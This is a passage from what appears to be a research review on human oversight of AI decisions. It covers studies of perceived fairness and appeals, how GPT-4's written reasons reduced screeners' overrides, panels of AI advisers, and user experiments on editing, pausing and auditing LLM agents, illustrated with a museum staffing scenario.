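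In the other version, the system divided the work according to the constraints of the task and how far the person's hand was from each piece. Only 31% of participants identified these factors, and 38% said they couldn't understand the allocation at all. The comparison is a little unfair, because it is easier to notice the effect of your own words than to guess a hidden rule. Still, people who had caused a decision didn't need a separate explanation. One participant also found the division of tasks more enjoyable.

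A person working with a robot can ask for the pleasant jobs without taking them from a colleague, but requests within a team of people may conflict, so it makes sense to settle some of the rules collectively. The OECD sponsored an experiment in doing this with workers from three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated system that managed their work. Workers, managers and members of the works council, which represents employees, discussed how to design the system and agreed on a version that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the quality of the jobs. This was their judgement, not a measurement of output, but they knew both the work and the likely grievances.

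### Human review can restore pay without seeming fairer

In the Minecraft experiment, some human managers saw the rule-based AI's suggested rating and could override it. Their overrides raised average pay to 26 cents per attempt, compared with 18 cents when the same AI decided alone, which closed most of the gap between AI and human pay. Since nobody established what each worker deserved, it isn't clear how many of these overrides improved on the AI's rating.

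Workers whose ratings a person had raised above the AI's suggestion considered their evaluations somewhat less fair than workers with an ordinary human manager did, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Workers under the AI alone showed no such drop. No one had told the first group that an AI had suggested a lower rating or that a person had raised it. They saw a human manager, and they judged disappointing ratings as people usually do when a human gives them. An employer who relied on fairness ratings might have concluded that the human reviewer wasn't worth paying for.

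Studies of perceived fairness usually describe the review to people without letting them experience it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans about imaginary decisions on where police should search people, which pupils a school should admit and where refugees should live. Each participant read about one of four levels of human involvement.

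| Who decides | Perceived fairness (1 to 7) | Perceived accuracy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who always analyses the case as well as using an algorithm | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred a human who used the algorithm and also studied every case, largely because they expected the combination to be more accurate. Their dislike of fully automated decisions remained after the researchers accounted for perceived accuracy, so it had another source. All the differences were small, and even the algorithm alone scored above the middle of the scale.

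To participants, a human who usually went along with the algorithm seemed about as fair as a human who decided everything. This suggests that an organisation could get most of the credit for human judgement while providing little of it. The description in the experiment told participants how often the official studied a case, but Priya would know only that the head of exhibitions had approved the plan, not how long the approval had taken.

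Two other experiments found no benefit from human involvement. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, from 2020, people who did small jobs on the website Mechanical Turk read about an algorithm that decided which of them would get a "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. According to Yurrita and colleagues, the study found no evidence that the process seemed fairer when a human supervised each decision.

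In Yurrita and colleagues' experiment on loans, a bank employee checked only the cases in which the algorithm was unsure. This didn't raise participants' ratings of the procedure, and exploratory analyses suggested that it slightly lowered ratings of consistency and freedom from bias. Some participants liked the algorithm because it treated everyone the same way, which a human might not do. Yet 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement, often so that the applicant could talk to someone. They seem to have wanted applicants to be heard, which an employee checking files in the background doesn't make possible.

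Sample size may partly explain the conflict with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results. In their study, adding a human who only sometimes studied the case raised perceived fairness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The loan experiment was much smaller and could easily have missed an effect of that size.

None of these survey experiments involved people waiting for a real decision about their work. Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr (2025) come closer in *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight*, an economic experiment that compares a human manager, an algorithm and an algorithm with human oversight. They note that the European AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems. Preliminary findings in their short conference paper indicate that oversight can improve decisions and increase workers' trust. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so readers can expect some benefit but can't tell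 whether it would justify the cost.

### A right to appeal is not the same as a voice

Unlike oversight, the right to appeal improved ratings of the loan procedure. Yurrita and colleagues found that most of the gain came from people agreeing that the applicant, Kim, could get the decision corrected. Ratings of whether Kim could express her views stayed negative, rising from −1.84 without an appeal to between −0.81 and −0.65 with one, on a scale from −3 to 3. Ratings of her influence over the result rose from −1.69 to no higher than −1.21.

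Participants may have doubted that an appeal would work, because they read that Kim had the right to one but not whether she used it or how often appeals succeed. At a workplace, people would learn this from their colleagues. If the first three people at the museum who pressed "Object" got their tasks changed, Priya would have much more reason to trust the button than if all three had been refused.

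It may also matter who hears the appeal. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites earlier research in which people thought an appeal was less fair when the original decision-maker heard it. The loan experiment tested two designs. In one, Kim could raise objections and add information, and the same system reconsidered the case, along with the same employee if one had been involved. In the other, a new person made a fresh decision using only the information Kim had already given. Both designs improved ratings of the procedure, and the difference between them was not significant, but participants thought using a new person was more ethical.

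Neither design gave Kim both new information and a new reviewer, and Priya would need both. A new reviewer who looked at the same file would find the same sentence about last year's accounts. If the LLM itself considered her correction, it might accept the correction and then find another reason to give her the budget.

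## Experiments with people who review an AI recommendation

Priya can only object to the plan, but the head of exhibitions has to approve it and can override the LLM by refusing. The main questions are whether reviewers with this power override the right decisions and whether the LLM's reasons help them do so. Researchers can test this quite directly by giving reviewers cases with a known answer or comparing their verdicts with those of an expert panel.

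### Screening applications with GPT-4

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises, gets thousands of applications a year, and its staff reject about half of them in a first screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran an experiment on this screening with 48 real applications to a 2024 competition on fairer access to healthcare. They recruited 228 screeners, who made about 3,000 decisions. Seventy-two of the screeners were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and most of the rest were business students.

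A screener had to reject an application that failed any of five criteria. Three were factual: the project had to have at least a prototype, address the competition's question and use technology. The other two required the screener to judge whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

Each screener worked under two of three conditions. The recommendations came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced. In one condition, screeners saw no recommendation. In another, they saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail the application on each criterion. In the third, they also saw GPT-4's reasons, about 200 words per criterion. The table shows how often screeners reached the same verdict as GPT-4. The first column is a baseline, since those screeners hadn't seen GPT-4's verdict.

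| GPT-4's verdict | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the shift came from the recommendation itself. Adding reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of judgement. Screeners overrode 56% of those rejections when they saw only the verdict and 44% when they also saw the reasons. The effect was about the same for experts and students.

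In interviews, MIT Solve's staff said that people tend to give an application the benefit of the doubt when there is no clear, objective reason to reject it. This may explain why the AI's written reasons influenced screeners in the cases where they did. A screener who vaguely feels that an application is weak will often let it through, but 200 fluent words about its weaknesses can seem like a clear reason to reject it.

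### Whether the reasons improved the decisions

Following GPT-4 more often would help if GPT-4 was right, but successive versions of the study differ on whether screeners who saw its reasons did better than people working alone. In the early version, screeners who saw only the recommendation picked better applications, as rated by outside judges, than either of the other groups. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a 2026 revision in which, as in the early version, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons.

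All three versions report that recommendations with reasons led to no better decisions than recommendations alone. For every 100 rejections on a matter of judgement, the reasons led screeners to make about 12 fewer overrides. A good share of those overrides would probably have been productive, because if most had been mistakes, dropping them should have improved decisions.

The 2026 revision supports this. According to Wright, it found that the reasons reduced productive overrides and led screeners to reject substantially more applications that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In terms of the earlier override formula, the reasons lowered *d*, the share of the AI's errors that people correct. Wright calls the evaluators "experienced", but about half of them were undergraduates on a business course, so the finding is not mainly about experienced professionals. This is less of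 a problem because the results were similar for experts and non-experts.

Adding a second reviewer is a common way to catch one reviewer's mistakes, but it works less well if both read the same persuasive text. In MIT Solve's normal process, two people judge each application separately and meet only if they disagree. Suppose that each agrees with GPT-4's judgement-based rejections at the rates in the table, independently of the other. Both would reject the application, with no discussion, 6% of the time if they saw no recommendation, 19% if they saw the recommendation and 31% if they also saw the reasons. A team with an unusual idea that GPT-4 rejects would therefore be about five times as likely to be eliminated without discussion when reviewers see the recommendation and reasons as when they see neither. The real figures would depend on how much the applications differ, but the risk should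 still rise.

GPT-4's strictness also depended partly on a cut-off the researchers set. They had it estimate how likely an application was to meet each criterion and counted anything below 75% as a fail, which led it to reject 28 of the 48. They chose this cut-off, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary, because MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half. An application that GPT-4 rated 70% likely to be good enough therefore reached the screeners as a rejection. Screeners might have reacted quite differently if they had seen that the estimate was 70%, just below the cut-off.

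### Why the screeners didn't check

Screeners had two and a half minutes per application. At 240 words a minute, the reasons for one criterion take 50 seconds to read, and the reasons for all five take more than four minutes. People who saw the reasons spent no longer on each decision than people who didn't, so any time they spent reading GPT-4's reasons left less time for the application itself. This fits the 2026 revision's explanation, quoted by Wright, that the reasons work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Because screeners had so little time, the result may also be worse than it would be for a reviewer with an hour.

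The researchers recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. Among screeners who saw reasons, those who clicked more were more likely to override GPT-4 when it had rejected an application on a factual criterion. Fok and Weld's theory would predict something like this, since a claim that a project has no prototype is easy to check against the application. But these screeners might have already thought GPT-4 was wrong and clicked more because they were looking for evidence.

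When the AI rejected an application on a matter of judgement, screeners who saw only the verdict were more likely to end up agreeing with it if they clicked more. Lane and colleagues suggest that people who saw only "fail" looked through the application to find out what was wrong, while those given a written explanation felt less need to. Reviewers may therefore check more when a verdict comes without an explanation, at least if they are curious about it.

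The 2025 version also found that screeners followed the reasons more when they were persuasive and when the reasons for different criteria were consistent with each other. But one model wrote all five accounts from the same application, so if it had misunderstood the project, it could easily have made the same mistake in all of them. Consistency would be better evidence if five people had each examined one aspect of the case.

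Several screeners proposed forming their own opinion before seeing GPT-4's. This would take more time and effort, but it would leave a record of the reviewer's initial opinion, which an organisation could use to see how often the AI changes people's minds and in which direction.

The screening experiment is probably the closest evidence on the head of exhibitions, who, like the screeners, has to judge an LLM's recommendation quickly and has little to lose personally. Whether Priya is the best person for the budget is a matter of judgement, and reasons discouraged overrides most on questions of that kind (see the table). But the head knows the five people and will see them every day, while the screeners never met the applicants. GPT-4 also gave the screeners a simple pass or fail, whereas a head who rejects a staffing plan has to come up with a better one.

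### Advice can discourage doubt without giving reasons

A reviewer can sometimes decline to judge a recommendation instead of accepting or overturning it. The head of exhibitions, for example, could say "I don't know enough about this" and ask the team. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects people's willingness to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong.

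Access to the AI almost eliminated people's willingness to decline to answer, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered more questions, were right about a third as often as people without AI, and were nearly twice as confident. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones led them to seek and follow the advice less and to decline more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

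Because the advice was always wrong, these experiments measure only how well people resist errors. With a system that is right 90% of the time, answering more questions would usually be an improvement. The result still matters for review because a reviewer is there to catch the other 10%, when it would help to stop and ask someone. The result also suggests that removing the reasons from an LLM's recommendation wouldn't restore independent judgement. In the screening experiment, the verdict alone nearly doubled agreement with GPT-4's judgement-based rejections.

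A similar problem occurred in medicine. DHInsights (2026), a health technology publication, reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. Some saw a basic AI prediction, and others saw additional information, such as an explanation written by an LLM. In some situations, adding explanations did more harm than good, apparently because they were too persuasive.

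These experiments are all short, so they don't show whether reviewers would, over months, learn where a system goes wrong or lose the ability to notice. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) raises the possibility of such a loss in firms that hand routine work to AI. Junior staff would miss the practice that teaches them to judge that work, and nobody would notice the gap until an unfamiliar problem came up. If the next head of exhibitions has never drawn up a staffing plan, they may have little to compare the LLM's plan with.

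### Explanations that give people a reason to doubt

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation that warned people about the AI's bias instead of justifying its recommendations. They asked 48 people with no legal training to grant or deny parole to a series of offenders. Each participant did this without AI, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups.

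The researchers built the cases so that any bias had to come from the participants. They made three copies of each real Florida defendant's criminal record, changing the sex, the race or both, so that every record belonged to a white man, a white woman, a black man and a black woman. They also gave the copies random names and ages so that these wouldn't hint at anything about the record. A participant who granted parole more often to the white offenders was therefore treating people with identical records differently. Other researchers use the same method to find hidden biases in LLMs.

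With the charts, participants showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone. However, much of this may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced across groups. Anyone who followed them would have become fairer, with or without a chart. The improvement in fairness was only marginal compared with the same kind of recommendations without charts.

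The charts also didn't describe a real system. The researchers generated the bias figures randomly and showed equal numbers of high-bias and low-bias charts, so a high figure gave no useful information about whether the recommendation next to it was right. Yet Daish and colleagues report that the charts improved people's performance as well as their fairness. If that result is real, the charts can't have worked by helping people identify which recommendations to distrust. Perhaps the mere mention of bias made people look more carefully at each case, an effect that might fade once they got used to it.

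Differences between the two studies could explain why this result seems to conflict with the screening experiment. GPT-4's reasons gave screeners grounds for agreeing with it, while the parole charts gave people grounds for caution. The clearest gain in the parole study was also over people deciding alone, and recommendations without reasons did well on that comparison too. The parole study found that adding an explanation to a recommendation had a small benefit for fairness, and the screening experiment found no benefit for quality. With 48 participants in one study and 228 in the other, these results do not differ much.

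These findings also fit older research on explanations that don't involve LLMs. In one experiment described by Daish and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's help but no more accurate. In another, the only explanation that affected trust was the AI's confidence in its own answer.

Another weakness of warnings about bias is that people may not want to see them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders who used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI marked down women or people who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. But when their own bonus depended on whether borrowers repaid, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Participants avoided the explanations less if these were labelled as purely financial, or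 if the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. They seem to have preferred not to know that they were profiting from discrimination.

The AI in this experiment recommended the most profitable decisions, so each override cost the lender money. Whether such an override is productive depends on whether the aim is profit or equal treatment. The same problem would come up at the museum if the LLM had correctly learned that people with young children miss more deadlines. Overriding it might delay the exhibition but still be right.

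Chan also found a case in which explanations did improve accuracy, because they complemented knowledge that the participant had and the AI lacked. Suppose the head of exhibitions remembers that someone other than Priya kept last year's accounts. A plan that lists only "Priya: budget" gives the head no reason to think of this, but adding "because she kept accurate accounts for last year's show" makes the mistake obvious. This may be the best argument for giving a reviewer reasons in a team, where people often know things about each other that no database records. But participants undervalued the explanations even when they were useful in this way, so the people whom an optional "Show reasons" link would help might not use it.

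### Panels of AI advisers

An organisation can consult several AI models to guard against one model's mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how this affects the person who makes the final decision. In their main experiment, 260 people in Japan saw 50 profiles each and predicted one of three things: whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They gave an answer, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again.

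The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 70% of cases. GPT-4o turned the factors behind each prediction into a short written explanation. On their own, participants were right about 64% of the time.

Three advisers were better than one for predicting income (74% correct against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), with no significant difference for reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Simple voting should do better than this if the advisers' errors are independent. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But these models all learned from the same data, so they would often have made the same mistakes. LLMs that share training data may well do the same.

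The results are more useful for cases where people and advisers disagreed. Participants answered before seeing any advice, so the researchers could count how often people kept a right answer when most of the advisers were wrong (a productive override) and how often they gave up a wrong answer when most of the advisers were right. The table shows both for groups of three advisers.

| Task | Kept a right answer: advisers unanimous | Kept a right answer: advisers split 2–1 | Corrected a wrong answer: advisers unanimous | Corrected a wrong answer: advisers split 2–1 |
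|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When all three advisers made the same mistake about someone's income, participants who had first answered correctly kept their answer only about one time in five. When one adviser dissented, they kept it three times in five. However, dissent also made people less likely to accept good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When people had first disagreed with most of the advisers, their final answers were right 47% to 51% of the time if the advisers were split and 53% to 57% of the time if they were unanimous.

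The advisers disagreed when the models gave different predictions, not at times the researchers chose. This probably happened more often on hard cases, so the table partly compares hard cases with easy ones. The table also doesn't show what would happen if a designer told one adviser to object to everything. People can learn from genuine disagreement that a case is uncertain, but they would soon learn to ignore an adviser who always disagreed.

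People who had five advisers improved on their first answers when the advisers split four to one, but not when they split three to two. Some found the disagreement confusing. A near-even split at least shows that the advice is uncertain, so a head of exhibitions who got three votes for Priya and two for Tom could ask them both directly.

Unanimity among LLM agents may be even less useful to a reviewer than it was here, where the advisers made their predictions separately. Ko and colleagues found that agents that read each other's answers before giving their own tend to go along with the majority, so five agents might agree on a plan only because the first three did. A reviewer would need to see what each agent had concluded before it read the others' answers.

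It is unclear whether the panels affected people's sense of autonomy. On the income task, participants with three advisers felt less strongly that they had made the decision on their own initiative (3.1 on a scale from 0 to 6) than those with one (3.9) or five (4.2). This was the only significant difference across ten questions on each of three tasks. About one or two would be expected by chance, so it is weak evidence that a panel makes people feel less in control. In another experiment with 88 people, presenting the advisers in a more human way increased people's sense of agency on some tasks and didn't make them conform more on average.

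### Reasons and moral pressure

When an AI answers a moral question, people may have nothing to check its answer against. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people gave obviously wrong answers because everyone else in the room had. They presented 165 people in Russia with 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered on its own. The others first heard answers from either a group of people or an AI. In 12 of the dilemmas, those answers went against what most people think is right.

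The group was six actors on a video call. An assistant played recordings of a robotic voice as the AI, so the experiment tests how people react to something they believe is an AI, not how a real model behaves. Some participants heard only the AI's choice, while others also heard a sentence or two justifying it with a principle such as minimising harm.

Participants conformed much more to an AI that gave a short argument than to one that gave no reasons, and nearly as much as they did to six actors who agreed with one another. On an index in which lower scores mean more conformity, participants averaged 1.56 with the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 with the AI that did, and 1.12 with the actors. The difference between the two kinds of AI was 0.8 standard deviations.

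People who change their minds after hearing an argument are not necessarily making a mistake, and the dilemmas had no right answers to judge them by. But the researchers had picked answers because they were unpopular, then written justifications for them. An LLM could do the same at the museum. It could justify giving Priya the budget because the exhibition needs her experience, or giving her the wall texts because people do their best work when they have chosen it. Both principles are reasonable, but the head of exhibitions can't tell from them which plan is better.

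This agrees with the screening experiment, in which GPT-4's reasons changed verdicts on matters of judgement but hardly affected factual ones. In both experiments, reasons had the most influence where people were least able to check them. The LLM could therefore give reasons for factual points, such as who is free in March, and present matters of judgement as a choice, with the arguments for each option. Neither experiment tested this, although Lane and colleagues suggest something similar.

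### How a little control makes people readier to follow

Researchers used to worry more about people ignoring good algorithms. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes often abandon it, even when it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they tested a remedy. They asked people to predict how well school pupils had done in a standardised maths test, and let them choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Far more people chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they made better predictions as a result.

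People who could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles were about as willing to use the model as people who could move it by 10. They seem to have wanted some control without caring much about the amount. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better than they were.

When a model beats human judgement, letting people adjust its forecasts slightly is close to ideal. People use the model, and the limit on adjustments stops them from making its forecasts much worse. But it also stops them from correcting large errors. If the model puts a pupil at the 80th percentile who belongs at the 40th, an adjustment of 2 percentiles would barely reduce the error.

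People were reluctant to use the model that gave only numbers, while the screeners at MIT Solve moved towards GPT-4's verdicts as soon as they saw them. For reviewers who already follow an AI too readily, being allowed only token changes could make things worse. For example, the museum might let the head of exhibitions move deadlines by a few days but not change who does what. The head could then adjust two dates, feel that the plan is partly their own, and approve it with Priya still assigned the budget on the basis of accounts she never kept.

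## User studies of LLM agents that can be corrected, paused or refused

People get more chances to correct an agent that works in steps than a finished recommendation. If the museum's LLM drew up the assignments in steps, the curator could edit its plan, approve each step, or read a record of its actions afterwards. Researchers have tested all three options with people who direct an agent, usually alone. The results therefore apply more to the curator than to Priya, who has to live with what the agent decides.

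### Editing a plan and approving each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, carried out the tasks in a simulation. It first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action.

One group of participants could edit the plan before the agent acted, by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. A second group saw each action before it happened and could approve it, send feedback or specify a different action. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Nobody could go back and edit the plan once the agent had started.

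Overall, involvement made little difference. The result was right 54% of the time when people could do neither and 56% when they could do both. But the effects varied a lot between tasks, as these three show.

| Task | The agent's main mistake | Neither | Plan editing | Step control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Put two transactions in one step of the plan | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
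| Planning a trip | Planned correctly, then often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Setting alarms | Seldom made one | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |

Involvement helped when people could act at the stage where the mistake occurred. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so someone had to split the currency step in two before the agent started. For the trip, the plan was correct, and people could see the mistake only when the agent picked an itinerary. Even when they could act at the right stage, most participants fixed neither mistake.

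Editing made results on the alarm task worse because the plan was already right. This fits the earlier override formula, since the currency task had no correct results to spoil and the alarm task had very few errors to fix. Participants deleted steps more often than they added or split them, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have deleted details that the agent needed. Current models write much better plans, so editing them may more often make results worse, as it did in the alarm task.

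The currency plan looked plausible but never worked unless someone edited it. Of the people who couldn't edit it, 80% to 89% trusted it to produce a correct result. Being able to edit plans didn't make people significantly better at judging this or any other flawed plan. One participant left most plans alone because "they looked fine".

Gaole He and colleagues counted trust in any imperfect plan as misplaced, which is too strict. Their credit card plan had a flaw, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time without help, so trusting the plan was reasonable.

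Plan editing made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating for users, and step control took more effort. Both lowered users' confidence in the stage they controlled but did not significantly change their general trust in the agent.

The museum's mistake about last year's accounts is more like the trip than the currency exchange. The curator would have no reason to edit the step "Give the budget to whoever kept last year's accounts", because it is sensible. The mistake appears only when the agent fills in Priya's name.

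### Changing one step without starting again

People may also hesitate to correct an agent because they don't know what else will change. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an Excel agent designed to reduce this worry. PISTA pauses whenever it has changed data or formulas, or made a choice that affects later steps. The user sees what it did, why, and which formula it used, and can then ask a question or request a change to that step alone. If the change affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the original so the user can compare the two.

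Sixteen people tried both PISTA and an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. With PISTA, they felt more in control, and 12 felt more ownership of the result. They also understood the work better. When they explained what the agent had done, they made an average of 4.4 relevant points with PISTA and 2.9 with the ordinary agent.

Participants completed about the same share of the task's requirements with PISTA (53%) as without it (50%), and noticed slightly more problems per session (2.1 against 1.8). Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them. Their results support this for understanding and morale but not for performance, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate improvement.

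Feeling in control may make people less careful. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking it. This is worrying because PISTA left almost half of the requirements unmet.

Branches could be useful to a team. For example, the museum could put the original plan next to one in which Priya and Tom swap tasks, so the five colleagues would have two complete plans to discuss. They would still have to decide who chooses between them.

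### Finding errors in a record of the agent's actions

Stepping in takes time, and many people would prefer to let the agent finish and check its work later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

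In the first, people used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one. Only three of the participants noticed. The agent had recorded its actions in text and screenshots, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

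The researchers then tried shorter displays of finished work and asked people whether the agent's answer was right. People identified wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some of the gap may be due to task difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this because it can show that an agent consulted a website but not that it misread the page.

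In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. People judged 77% of answers correctly with this version and 73% with the ordinary record, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. They caught errors faster (in 230 seconds instead of 271), but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6).

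The ticks may have caused some of that false confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's reports, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. At the museum, a similar display might put a tick next to "has experience of keeping accounts" because the system attributes someone else's work to Priya.

The list of assumptions seems more promising for a team. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price, all of which are defensible. Similarly, an assumption such as "experience matters more than wishes" would give the five people at the museum something specific to disagree about before they argued over names.

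### Lapses that people don't notice

People may miss an error because they didn't check or because they checked the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, separated these two causes in a controlled experiment. They asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had a flaw that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent flaw, which the tests didn't catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

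People readily noticed a problem when the tests failed, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent flaws (39%), close to the 40% in the earlier invented examples. When they missed a flaw, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond running the supplied tests, but their check was often too general to reveal the flaw. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

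In 35 cases, people produced evidence that could expose the flaw. Twenty-six of these ended in a fix. In five, people didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the flaw but failed to fix it. Two other cases also ended in a fix after people found the flaw without a targeted check.

This makes careful oversight hard to observe. Counting how often users interrupt an agent or check its work would not reveal it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who fixed a silent flaw spent nearly twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate success.

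After three tasks, the researchers showed the programmers how their solutions had done, and the share of silent flaws the programmers fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but aimed their checks better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant suspected "a trap" after seeing the results. In an ordinary job, people may never find out which of their approvals were wrong.

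A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent flaws after a visible failure than before one.

Experience with the task seems to help people fix flaws more than experience with AI agents does. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent flaws and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of museum work, the museum should have its plans checked by someone who has kept a budget or written wall texts, even if they have never used the software.

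The experiment doesn't show whether the programmers' checking improved the code overall, because the results don't include how often the programmers damaged correct code. He et al. found that people quite often damage correct plans.

### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

In a group, one person's decision to keep control can affect everyone else's results. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people, who bargained in groups of three. Each player valued the coloured chips differently, so they could all gain by trading. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined.

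Every group played three games, each with a different assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The *adviser* suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. The *coach* commented on a move the player had already drafted. The *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop the move. Players could also act without the assistant on any turn.

When asked which assistant they would want in another game, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none. One person who chose the adviser liked still having "full control".

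The groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Groups with the delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more, those with the coach about 3 more, and those with the adviser less than 1 more. The paper's abstract describes the 8-point difference as significant, but it isn't after correcting for the testing of three assistants (p = 0.10). The researchers also didn't randomly assign groups to play with or without AI, since the groups without it came from the earlier experiment.

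Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making them smaller than larger. After the coach's feedback, they kept their original decision to accept or decline a trade 96% of the time, even when the coach had recommended the opposite.

This can't be the whole explanation, because accepted trades that began with the adviser produced almost as much joint gain as those that began with the delegate (3.2 and 3.3 points). The gap was larger for trades that players proposed without help, which were worth 2.7 points in adviser games and 3.1 in delegate games. Perhaps the delegate's offers prompted other players to make better ones, but it is unclear why the adviser's offers, which were about as good, didn't do the same. The assistants also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which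 left users of the adviser and coach less time to think.

Players who never let the delegate make an offer gained at least as much as those who did. They may have been better at bargaining. But if the delegate improved the market for everyone, a player could keep control and still benefit from other people giving it up.

This experiment is a weak argument for removing the override, because the game left out much of what makes an override valuable in a team. The researchers had fixed what each chip was worth to each player, whereas a delegate acting for Priya at the museum would have to guess how much she wanted the wall texts. The players were also strangers using pseudonyms in a single session. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people prefer cautious, even trades partly because these build trust, but the players had no later dealings in which to benefit from that trust.

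One possible compromise is a veto window, in which the agent's decision takes effect unless someone stops it within a set time. Zhu and colleagues propose this but didn't test it. It would help someone like Priya, who will see at once that the plan is wrong about her. It would be less useful for errors that look plausible to everyone, because the window would close before anyone thought to object.

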